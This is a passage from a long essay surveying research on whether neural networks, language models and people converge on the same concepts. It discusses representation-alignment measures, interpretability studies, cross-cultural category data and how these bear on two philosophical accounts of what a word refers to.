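They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also derive convergence in an idealised world for a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Such a network does best when the similarity of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

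PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every image and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event in the world, images and sentences have the same PMIs, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. This condition doesn't hold in practice, because captions leave out most of what is in a picture and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot reach the same representation from fundamentally different information.

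### Same neighbours, different boundaries

Suppose one network represents objects by their temperature and another by how hot they feel. If the test inputs are all bowls of soup, each bowl will have the same neighbours in both networks, and the networks will get a perfect score for agreement. An aluminium tray and a wooden board at the same temperature would reveal the difference, because only the temperature network places them together. But if the test set contains a thousand bowls, one tray and one board, the average score will hardly change.

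A high score is therefore evidence that two networks organise the test inputs alike, but only weak evidence about where either would draw the boundary of *hot*. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that alignment depends on the test inputs as well as the networks, and that we can hardly expect it for inputs far from the training data. Disputes about a concept's boundary often concern such unusual inputs.

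*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what determines a representation's content. The problem is the same as with the cat on a dark night, because even a perfect match between two networks would not show whether they represent dogs or a wider class that includes some cats.

### Were the scores inflated?

Huh and colleagues also reported a weaker trend on another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of test inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can get higher scores without their representations being more alike. One reason is their width, since even unrelated representations get a high CKA score when vectors have many dimensions and there are few test inputs. Some models in this experiment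 had eight dimensions for every test input. The other reason is their depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the right images, and recompute the best match many times. They then set a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds, and replace a raw score s with

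(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

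Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair that actually matches best. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of each model taken separately. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence on distances remains an open question.

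Shi and colleagues also prove that CKA can miss a real agreement. They consider two networks that learn from the same simplified world with different training objectives. Given enough data, the networks rank all distances in the same order but space them differently. If D is a squared distance in one network, the other has

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant. With t = ½, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks get. Yet if a concept covers everything within a certain distance of an example, it has an exact counterpart in the other network, with a different cut-off. A low CKA score is therefore poor evidence that two networks cannot share a boundary.

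Results also vary with the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions from one input to another instead of the distances. It reports that 44 vision and language models share these directions after a rotation or reflection. However, two models could share the direction from cold to hot and still place the boundary of *hot* at different temperatures.

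### Coarse and fine agreement

Huh and colleagues' test set had only 1,024 pairs, so an image's ten nearest neighbours were the closest 1% of the set and might not be very close. A picture of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours only because the set contained nothing more similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore drew neighbours from a larger set. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

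With more candidates, each model's nearest neighbours are closer matches, but vision and language models agree less on which items are nearest because they measure similarity differently. For a photo of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement did not drop in this way between two vision models or between two language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. They also found that the tendency of stronger language models to align better with vision models levels off among recent models.

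At least part of the fall to 0.008 comes from comparing the models at a finer scale, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, ten neighbours out of millions cover much shorter distances than ten out of a thousand. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of the larger set instead of the closest ten, the score remained stable. The fall does not mean that the models agree less than Huh and colleagues thought about the things they originally compared.

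Vision and language models may both distinguish gemstones from cars, but it matters more to the vault's owner whether they both distinguish a diamond from an excellent fake. The evidence that the two kinds of model converge is weakest for things this similar.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same things in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one network's vectors into the other's without being told which ones correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text encoders, which turn passages of text into vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to map each encoder's vectors into and out of a common space, without training on labelled pairs of the two encoders' vectors for the same passage.

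In translations from one encoder to two others, the translated vector was closest to the correct passage's vector 99% and 95% of the time. Without translation, the correct passage ranked about 4,100th on average. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because a successful translation requires the two encoders' arrangements of passages to match in enough detail to identify individual passages.

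The match was still inexact. In the first case, the translated vector and the correct one had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. That is close enough to identify the right passage when the others are further away, but a denser set of passages might contain closer ones. Finding the passage about a diamond also doesn't show that both encoders would classify a fake the same way. And all these encoders learned from text that people wrote, so they might share people's categories for that reason alone.

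### Do networks share individual features?

The studies so far compare whole arrangements of inputs, but the owner wants to find one concept. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks form analogous features, meaning internal quantities that each respond to something in particular. Their examples were detectors for edges and curves that appeared in several image classifiers, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Margot Stakenborg argues in *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) that networks unsurprisingly agree on such detectors because they are roughly the best way to encode an image. The evidence for features such as *dog* or *tree* is thinner, though Huh and colleagues cite "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

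Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite another network's vectors as combinations of a few features from a long list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed that determined the initial weights. For lists of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable lists than the newer one that many researchers prefer.

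The world and the language model were the same in these runs, so the 70% that changed shows that this tool does not find a unique list. It cannot show that different minds have different concepts. One list might divide diamonds into rough and cut, and another into natural and synthetic. Each would then contain *diamond* as a combination of two features, much as Bob's positions at steps 480 and 520 together approximate Alice's position at step 500. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a list as a useful way of dividing up the network's activity, not as the features the network truly uses. Researchers who find a feature that fires for diamonds still need to test whether it also fires for fakes.

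### Molecules and planets

Scientific models are a better test of convergence in one respect, because they are not trained on everyday photographs or writing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models that differ in architecture, training task and input format for atoms and molecules. It uses two datasets of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. The models' representations aligned significantly, and more closely as performance improved.

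People still chose these structures and decided how to describe them. Models of this kind usually receive each atom's chemical element but no information about its neutrons. They would all treat a carbon-14 diamond like an ordinary one, but only because chemists had left the difference out of the description. So we couldn't use their agreement to decide whether carbon-14 counts as *carbon*.

The clearest evidence against convergence comes from a model that Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained to predict planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The model predicts orbits accurately, even in solar systems it has not seen. They then gave it a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate to forces that follow Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with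 the square of the distance. But when they searched for a formula that fitted this model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the failure, it occurred even with 20 billion training tokens, and the reason was unclear.

Accurate orbits do not require a concept of gravity. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. For a planet much lighter than its star, the size a and period T of the ellipse even determine the planet's acceleration at distance r from the star:

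acceleration = 4π²a³ / (T²r²)

For the Earth this gives about 0.006 metres per second squared. Someone who knew only the ellipses would have the information to work out the acceleration, just as Bob has the information about temperature when he remembers every molecule. But they would have no variable for gravity and nothing to apply to a falling apple.

This result counts against the claim that every accurate predictor contains the same abstractions. But Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well, and they allow that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. A model that had to predict the motion of apples, tides and spacecraft in addition to planets would benefit more from representing gravity.

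### Shared data or a shared world?

Even where networks agree, they may have learned their shared concepts from people instead of from the world. Stakenborg accepts that convergence is happening and thinks we should expect it. People photograph and write about things that interest them, mostly at the scale of everyday objects. A vision model and a language model may arrive at similar concepts of *car* because both learn from how people photograph and describe cars. Models trained on simulations of quantum mechanics or the early universe might arrive at quite different concepts.

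Similar architectures may also make networks resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average CKA score of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 after it, so a score of 0.6 is not by itself evidence that networks have learned the same thing. Untrained networks can look alike because they pass on similarities already present in their inputs, so the drop doesn't show that training only drives networks apart. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text in one direction were more similar to each other on CKA than to a model that reads it in both. The nearest-neighbour measure did not show this difference, and the study covers only four models, so it leaves the cause open.

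The best reply to Stakenborg is that shared data and a shared world partly overlap as explanations. People chose to photograph cars, but the front and back of a car move together regardless of that choice. Human data contains many regularities that nobody put there, and a network that learns them has learned something about the world. A commenter on Stakenborg's essay makes a similar argument from their own experiments. When they shuffled the order of events in their training data, the network lost 95% of the signal it had been using. The same method, which learns from what occurs together, also raised a measure of accuracy on gene expression from 0.534, close to guessing, to 0.902.

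These figures are self-reported, and the first is weak evidence because the order of events in a novel is also human-made. The gene-expression result is more interesting, but it suggests that one method works in two fields, not that two learners found the same concept. The general reply still seems right about *car* and *tree*, but it is less convincing about where people draw a line between two similar things, because that may depend on which differences they chose to record.

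### Does physics have a single set of abstractions?

Stakenborg also argues that more varied data might not lead to a single world model, because physics itself uses different theories at different scales. For example, ray optics treats light as travelling along lines, while wave optics treats it as waves. The first theory does not always emerge smoothly from the second as the wavelength shrinks. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need further concepts to describe what happens. If theories of different scales do not fit together neatly, a learner with data from every scale might end up with a patchwork of models.

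The argument from natural abstractions is compatible with a patchwork of theories. It requires learners that predict the same things at the same scale to find the same summaries, but those summaries need not all come from one theory. Alien opticians could model light as rays for spectacles and as waves for thin films, as human opticians do. *Diamond* would be a natural abstraction if it belonged to one well-defined patch.

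Stakenborg's more troublesome objection is that even the summaries at a single scale depend on the observer's choices. Her example is the entropy of a gas, which physicists calculate by dividing its possible states into cells of an arbitrary size and counting the cells. For a fixed number of particles, however, changing the cell size adds the same constant to every entropy, so it does not affect predictions about which way heat will flow.

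The choice of which properties to measure matters more. Suppose someone removes a barrier between two isotopes of neon and lets them mix. A physicist who can distinguish the isotopes will say that the entropy has increased, and one who cannot will say that nothing has changed. Each is right about the quantities they track. Two learners at the same scale can therefore have different natural summaries if they measure different properties, as Oscar and his counterpart did before and after the assay.

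### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate shared data from shared world, experimenters would need to vary one while holding the other fixed. They could do this with simulated worlds. In the first world, a stone's sparkle, hardness and conductivity all depend on a hidden substance. In the second, each property is as common as in the first, but the properties vary independently. The experimenters would train networks on records from each world and compare them in pairs:

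| | Same sensors and choice of scenes | Different sensors and choice of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same world** | World and recording shared | Only the world shared |
| **Different worlds** | Only the recording shared | Neither shared |

The left-hand column should have the higher scores if networks agree mainly because of how people record the world, and the top row should have them if the world itself matters more. Each cell would need pairs of networks with similar architectures, pairs with different architectures, and untrained networks for comparison. The experimenters would also have to check that each set of sensors carried enough information to identify the substance, since otherwise the networks could disagree just because one lacked evidence.

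Similarity scores would not be enough, as the bowls of soup illustrate. The experimenters should fit a translation between two networks using only ordinary stones, and teach one network to recognise the hidden substance from ordinary examples. They could then present fakes that neither network had encountered and check whether the translated concept classified them as the original did. Agreement in the top right-hand cell would be good evidence that a shared world can produce a shared boundary without shared records.

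A simulation might make this too easy, because its designers decide how sharply the hidden substances differ. A harder test would compare a model trained on text with one trained only on sonar, radar or chemical sensor data collected at randomly chosen places and times. People would still have built the instruments, but they would not have pointed them at things they already had words for.

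## Which human concepts would other accurate minds also have?

A mind that knew the world only through sonar or chemical sensors might share the human concept of *diamond* but not the concept of *friendship*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, makes the most specific prediction about which concepts such a mind would share. He expects the most overlap for concepts that help predict the natural world, less for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind.

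### From electrons to human values

Yudkowsky made this prediction in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth had guessed that most of their disagreement about AI came from Yudkowsky basically rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right to reject it.

Yudkowsky, replying to Wentworth's more sweeping guess, expects the match to vary by concept. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects a worse match for "affordances", the actions that things make possible, such as sitting on a chair. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, such as *easy to understand*, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about the thinker. An AI for which nothing counts as effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them,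 and have no general notion of easiness. He adds that this concept may still be general enough for an AI to have a matching one.

Other examples in the discussion are *appealing*, which is reflective, and *apple*, *gluon* and *marriage*, which are not. *Marriage* counts as non-reflective because someone who has never wanted to marry can still tell who is married. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective. One contributor explains that many human values concern how people feel or how much control they have over their own future. A robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would not need such concepts, and would have to consider itself only if it were blue.

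Another commenter objects that what is reflective for one mind can be an ordinary external fact for another. Someone studying an intelligent alien species could learn what its members find easy to understand without finding the same things easy. Wentworth made a similar point when he answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later. He thought *easy for a human to understand* might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people, though he was not confident. But he would not expect an AI to use the concept as people do. For example, a student uses it to choose a textbook, while an AI might use it only to predict which textbook the student will finish.

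A learner without warm skin would need the concept of felt heat only to predict people. That may be enough for the latent-variable and externalist accounts of reference to agree, since both require only that something in the AI's model represents what the human concept is about, not that the AI thinks with the concept as people do.

Wentworth's reply assumes that an AI would use such concepts to predict people. Elsewhere in the discussion, he describes an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It would correctly predict everything people say about difficulty without using a concept of difficulty in its reasoning, much as Bob could predict a gas by remembering every molecule. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this. He uses the example to show that an AI could be very good at dealing with people without using their ontology.

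A commenter in the discussion holds a third view, that very powerful AIs would come to model the world similarly to one another but differently from humans, because predicting much better than people do would require different concepts. Such an AI could still understand people, as an adult can understand a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people. The adult can predict what the child will say about the government without believing that this division explains much about governments.

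If this commenter is right, accurate minds converge on a set of concepts that doesn't include human ones. The argument that the two accounts agree would then fail, because its human-compatibility premise would be false. But the four-year-old also has concepts of *cat* and *water*, and growing up does not replace those. So the third view could be right about only some human concepts.

### How far do people agree with one another?

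One commenter asked whether two people would have the same problem with each other, since their brains differ too. Others answered that human brains share nearly the same architecture, so people should differ from each other much less than they differ from AIs. Agreement among people is therefore an easy first test of whether other minds would share a concept. If a concept varies widely between communities, there is less reason to expect it in a mind with a different architecture and different senses.

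In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that children can learn a word from one or two examples because they have already sorted things into well-separated clusters, and need only about one example per cluster to attach the right words. As a small check, they ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of about 150 irises. Each run's label for a flower carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Someone guessing one label from the other would therefore be wrong for at most 11% of the flowers.

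Both runs used the same program and the same measurements, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds that measure different things. Children who agree about a word also have the same kind of brain and speak the same language, and the language may itself make their concepts more alike. Psychologists have found that learning a common label for unfamiliar shapes can make people's mental representations of those shapes more similar.

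Better evidence comes from communities that developed their concepts separately. The biologist Ernst Mayr found that villagers in the mountains of New Guinea had names for nearly all the bird species he distinguished there. The villagers hunted the birds and Mayr classified them for museums, so people with different interests had arrived at nearly the same kinds. Convergence would explain this, because birds of one local species look, sing and nest alike, so observing one lets us predict a lot about the next, and few birds fall between species.

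Broader folk categories match scientific ones less well. Botanists don't classify trees as a single evolutionary group, because tall woody plants evolved many times. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. *Tree*, Wentworth's favourite example, could still be a natural abstraction, since wood and height have the same consequences for builders and birds whatever a plant's ancestors were. But a mind that wanted to predict a plant's genes would group plants by ancestry instead, as botanists mostly do.

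People also agree less about the names of artefacts. In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues compared how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese name everyday containers. The three groups judged the containers' similarity in much the same way but drew the boundaries between names in different places. Chinese speakers, for example, use one common word for many containers that English speakers call either "bottle" or "jar". So people who perceive the same similarities can have concepts with different boundaries, as two neural networks can.

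A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* raises a related doubt about whether *chair* is a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats vary greatly in shape, but one person can sit on any of them. The commenter thinks this unites them in a different way from how dogs or gases are united. In Yudkowsky's terms, *chair* is a concept about an affordance, so a mind that never dealt with bodies that sit would have no use for it.

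Colour words vary too. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, while English uses *blue* for both. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues have analysed colour naming as a trade-off between keeping a vocabulary simple and conveying more with it, and have extended the analysis to animal names, as Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) mention in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. This trade-off need not have a single best solution, because a language with three colour words and one with eleven could both be efficient for their size. We might then expect every efficient speaker with human eyes to have some colour concepts, but not necessarily *blue*.

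Animals have minds that differ more from ours. Another commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* cites studies in which people grouped objects mainly by shape, while dogs relied more on size and texture, and suggests that which concepts are useful may depend on a mind's goals. The essay's author agrees that senses, experience and goals will all make a difference, but hopes that some concepts are so useful that almost any mind will acquire them.

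### Everyday categories in people and language models

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with people, using classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted categories such as furniture and birds. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match.

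The models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and simple methods from the early 2010s did about as well as recent models. Broad categories such as *bird* and *furniture* therefore seem easy to learn from patterns of word use. A learner without human text might not learn the same categories.

The models did worse on typicality. One would expect a model with the human concept *bird* to place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin". For most models, the correlation between a word's closeness to its category and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This is a psychological difference, but it matters less for reference, since two minds can disagree about which birds are typical and still refer to the same class.

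Shani and colleagues also argue that people's categories are less efficient than the models' clusters. They score a set of categories by

I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its category)

Here I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category C gives about its identity X. For example, if two birds and two tools form two categories, learning an item's category gives 1 bit. β sets how much the distances count, and a lower total means better compression. The models' clusters consistently scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models tend towards compression, while people keep richer categories that support flexible reasoning.

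This would be a problem for Wentworth, who expects minds with limited memory to settle on the most compact useful summaries, but the comparison favours the models. The clustering method groups items whose vectors are close together, which directly lowers the second term, while people did not form their categories by looking at a model's vectors. The score also did not predict how well the models did on a test of general knowledge, so a lower score may not mean a better set of concepts.

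Sorting items into clusters doesn't reveal exactly where a concept stops. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, tested boundaries more directly by asking people and AI systems both ordinary questions, such as "Is a car a vehicle?", and implausible ones, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" A model can answer the first by repeating a pattern from its training text, but hardly anyone has written about whether olives are vehicles. The systems sometimes treated words as belonging to categories such as vehicles and clothing, counted several vegetables as fruit, and classed items from other categories as weapons. These differences from people's answers also led to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

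Some of these answers are easier to defend than others. If one of the vegetables was a tomato, a botanist would agree that it is a fruit, and an externalist who thinks that people defer to botanists would have some reason to accept the model's answer. People do use hammers as weapons, but a word is a vehicle only in a metaphor. Model and human concepts can differ over olives and words even though models are trained on so much text about vehicles. This supports the suspicion that close agreement about ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement about a concept's boundaries.

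Researchers can also look inside a model for features that match human concepts. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought that features found in Claude and GPT-4 had nearly settled the debate in Wentworth's favour. In Claude, for instance, the Golden Gate Bridge was related to San Francisco, Alcatraz and other bridges. The GPT-4 study's first author disagreed, saying that many people overrate how well such features match human concepts. He or his colleagues had found a neuron in an earlier model, GPT-2, that seemed to respond to the word "stop". But most instances of "stop" did not activate it, because it responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". To establish a match, researchers have to check that a feature responds to all instances of the concept and to nothing else.

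### Abstract and moral concepts

In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models. In one, participants listed the properties or situations that abstract nouns brought to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and mere word associations. They then checked whether models and people gave each type of answer to the same nouns.

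The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the other experiment, which used different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

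When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to emotion, morality, colour and other dimensions, the best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, not far below the human figure of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening those features made the models produce more answers of the corresponding kind. Across the two tasks, the models could predict how people relate a word to emotion but did not bring in emotion on their own where people would, which resembles what Wentworth expects for reflective concepts.

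The low correlations may overstate how much the concepts differ. The 0.97 figure compares groups of people, and a single person would match the average less closely than a second group does. People can also associate different things with a concept and still apply it to the same cases. On hearing "justice", one person may think of a courtroom and another of a playground, but they may still agree about which punishments are just.

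*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an older comparison of 4,442 words, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on emotion and less well on sensory and motor experience. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. Both sets of ratings were about people, since how strongly people experience something through touch or movement depends on their bodies. The result therefore does not necessarily reverse Yudkowsky's order, even though emotions are reflective and sights and movements belong to the physical world. It may show only that people write more informatively about their feelings than about their sensory and motor experience.

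AIs and people differ more on concepts that involve a value judgement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude rated texts for bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, but only 0.26 to 0.51 with people's. This seems to fit the third view, in which AIs converge with one another but not with us, though similar training data could also explain the result.

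The study also suggests another explanation. The researchers gave raters different definitions of bias, and in almost every comparison the choice of definition affected the models' ratings more than people's. The models seem to have applied whichever definition they received, while people relied on the concept of bias they already had. If so, part of the disagreement came from how literally the models followed instructions, and a model could still contain a good match for the ordinary human concept.

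In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 language models internally represent moral concepts. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect which actions people consider more typical of a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems. The researchers then directly trained models' representations to match the pattern in human moral judgements, and report safety gains that generalise. If this works, a network can represent something close to human moral categories, but learning to predict text does not reliably produce them.

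### Concepts that people learned from a machine

These studies started with human concepts and tested whether a machine shared them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did the reverse, testing whether people could learn a machine's concepts. The machine was AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and became better at solving others of the same kind.

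The experiment gives some evidence that concepts can be translated between different kinds of mind. AlphaZero's training used no data from human players, so such data cannot explain why people were able to learn from it. But the experiment also counts against the idea that accurate minds reach the same concepts unaided, because people had played chess for centuries without finding the ones they learned from AlphaZero.

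Chess also makes the task easier than usual because people and AlphaZero already share the same observables (the board), rules and goal. A grandmaster who solves more positions has learned something useful, but their concept may not have the same boundary as AlphaZero's.

### Monogamy, consciousness and honesty

For many concepts that people care about, researchers have not worked out what the theory of natural abstractions implies. *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes examples to work through, starting with balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, moving on to dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ending with *monogamy* and *consciousness*. The author set these as exercises for later essays, so they show that the theory is incomplete but not that it fails.

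*Monogamy* shows why the exercise is hard. Let X₁ and X₂ be a couple's behaviour in two different years. If *monogamy* were a natural latent, either year's behaviour would reveal whether the couple was monogamous, and knowing that they were would account for everything the two years had in common. But a secret affair may leave no trace in the behaviour others can observe, and the couple's habits, health and income also contribute to what the years have in common.

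Even if the observables are limited to mating and raising young, more than one concept fits them. Biologists distinguish animals that raise their young in pairs from those that mate only with their partner, because many songbirds do the first without the second. Human monogamy usually involves a promise as well. An accurate mind could therefore have separate concepts for pairing, mating and promising, and none that corresponds exactly to *monogamy*.

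*Consciousness* raises a difficulty at an earlier stage, because the theory starts from observables and people disagree about which ones would reveal consciousness. Each person also seems to know their own consciousness without inferring it from behaviour. If any concept is reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, this one is, and no accepted test would show whether another mind had it.

A commenter on the essay proposes adding *honesty*, but doubts that it would make sense to a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal. People who put out ant traps deceive the ants, which carry home poison they mistake for food. We don't call this dishonest, apparently because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The commenter worries that *honesty* may apply only between agents at a similar level who trade with each other, in which case a much more capable AI might see no reason to apply it to people.

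Another commenter compares two ways of deceiving an enemy in war. Laying an ambush is deceptive, but few people would call it dishonest. Waving a white flag to lure soldiers into a trap is dishonest, because it undermines a way of surrendering that benefits both sides. This suggests that part of *honesty* could be a natural abstraction, since any group that relies on signals has a reason to track who sends false ones. But which acts count as signals seems to depend on what the group has agreed to protect, and humans have no such agreement with ants.

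*Honesty* may also include approval in its definition, as *pest* and *contamination* include disapproval. On this view, people hesitate to call an ambush dishonest partly because they think it can be justified. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) discuss "dual-character concepts", which the psychologists Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described. Such a concept has one set of criteria based on concrete features and another based on a value, and something can meet one set but not the other. Someone who runs experiments all day without caring what is true is a scientist by the concrete criteria, but arguably not by the value-based ones.

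If *honesty* is like this, an AI could match only half of it. It might accurately track whether a speaker's words are true and whether the speaker believes them, because both help predict what listeners will do. To match the other half, it would have to represent what people approve of, which differs between communities.

### How strong is the evidence for each kind of concept?

The table grades the evidence that accurate minds in general would share a concept, rather than the evidence that language models do.

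| Kind of concept | Examples | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local species | A kind of bird | Strong among people, missing for other minds | Communities with different interests distinguish nearly the same birds |
| Substances and physical quantities | Carbon, temperature | Mixed | Models of molecules resemble one another, but a model can predict orbits without a concept of gravity |
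| Broad everyday categories | Tree, fruit, vehicle | Mixed | Language models find the broad groups, but disagree with people about some boundaries |
| Artefacts and colours | Bottle, chair, blue | Mixed | People perceive similar resemblances but name things differently |
| Abstract and social concepts | Justice, marriage | Mixed | Models can predict people's ratings, but associate the words with different things |
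| Moral and value-laden concepts | Honesty, media bias | Mixed, mostly negative | Models agree with one another more than with people, and often blur moral categories |
| Reflective concepts | Easy to understand, consciousness | Missing | No study here separates having the concept from having read about it |

The grades roughly follow Yudkowsky's order, but they don't confirm it. The evidence about substances and physical quantities is weaker than one might expect, because a language model trained on physics textbooks can use the concept of an electron without having discovered it independently. *Species* gets a higher grade than *temperature* mainly because separate human communities have named birds independently over thousands of years, whereas physicists from different countries learn from one another.

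The lower rows may overstate how much an AI trained without human text would share with people. Language models are trained on what people say about effort, boredom and regret, and could copy the distinctions from that text. A fairer test for the concept *easy to understand* would train a model on recordings of what people do, with all language removed. Researchers could then look for a quantity inside the model that predicts which tasks people will give up on, and check whether it also predicts this for tasks unlike any in the recordings. If it did, Wentworth would have evidence that minds that only observe people also form this concept.

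## In which cases do the two accounts give different answers?

The metal tray is one of many cases in which a word has two candidate referents and the latent-variable and externalist accounts can give different answers. The table groups these cases by where the second candidate comes from, on the assumption that the person's variable covers only what the person believes and can check.

| Case | Latent-variable account | Externalism | Would convergence remove the difference? |
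|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike with a different nature: moissanite sold as diamond | Diamond, if it fits everything in the person's model | Not diamond | Usually, because different natures tend to have different effects |
| One word for two kinds: jade | Both minerals are jade | Depends on which stones people have used the word for | No, because an accurate model would contain both minerals |
| A term that later theory splits: "mass" | Whichever quantity the person relies on, if either | Usually both quantities equally | No, because both quantities are useful |
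| Nested kinds: water and heavy water | Whichever kind suits the person's purposes, if either | Whichever kind speakers intended, if either | No, because the wider and narrower kinds are both useful |
| No kind behind the term: the catoblepas, a mythical beast | Nothing | The real animal behind the stories | No, because an accurate model would contain only the animal |
| A kind defined by use: chairs and sofas | Whatever the person counts as one | Whatever the community counts as one | Not where convention sets the boundary |

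### Lookalikes and mixed kinds

Since the late 1990s, jewellers have sold moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon, as a cheaper alternative to diamond. It conducts heat so well that the probes many jewellers then used to detect fakes gave the reading for diamond. If a jeweller's variable *diamond* covered only sparkle, scratching glass and the probe's reading, moissanite would count as diamond on the latent-variable account. An externalist would say the jeweller was wrong to call those stones diamonds.

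Convergence helps here because diamond and moissanite differ in other ways. Moissanite is lighter, and it splits light into two rays, so the far edges of a cut stone look doubled under a magnifier. A model that predicts these effects has to distinguish the two crystals. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* similarly argues that what people learn from one sample of water applies to the next because the samples share a chemistry. If the jeweller's variable is a rough version of the summary an accurate model would use, the variable excludes moissanite after all.

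If XYZ matched water in every effect anyone could ever measure, a learner would predict no better by distinguishing the two, so convergence would give no reason to expect the learner to distinguish them.

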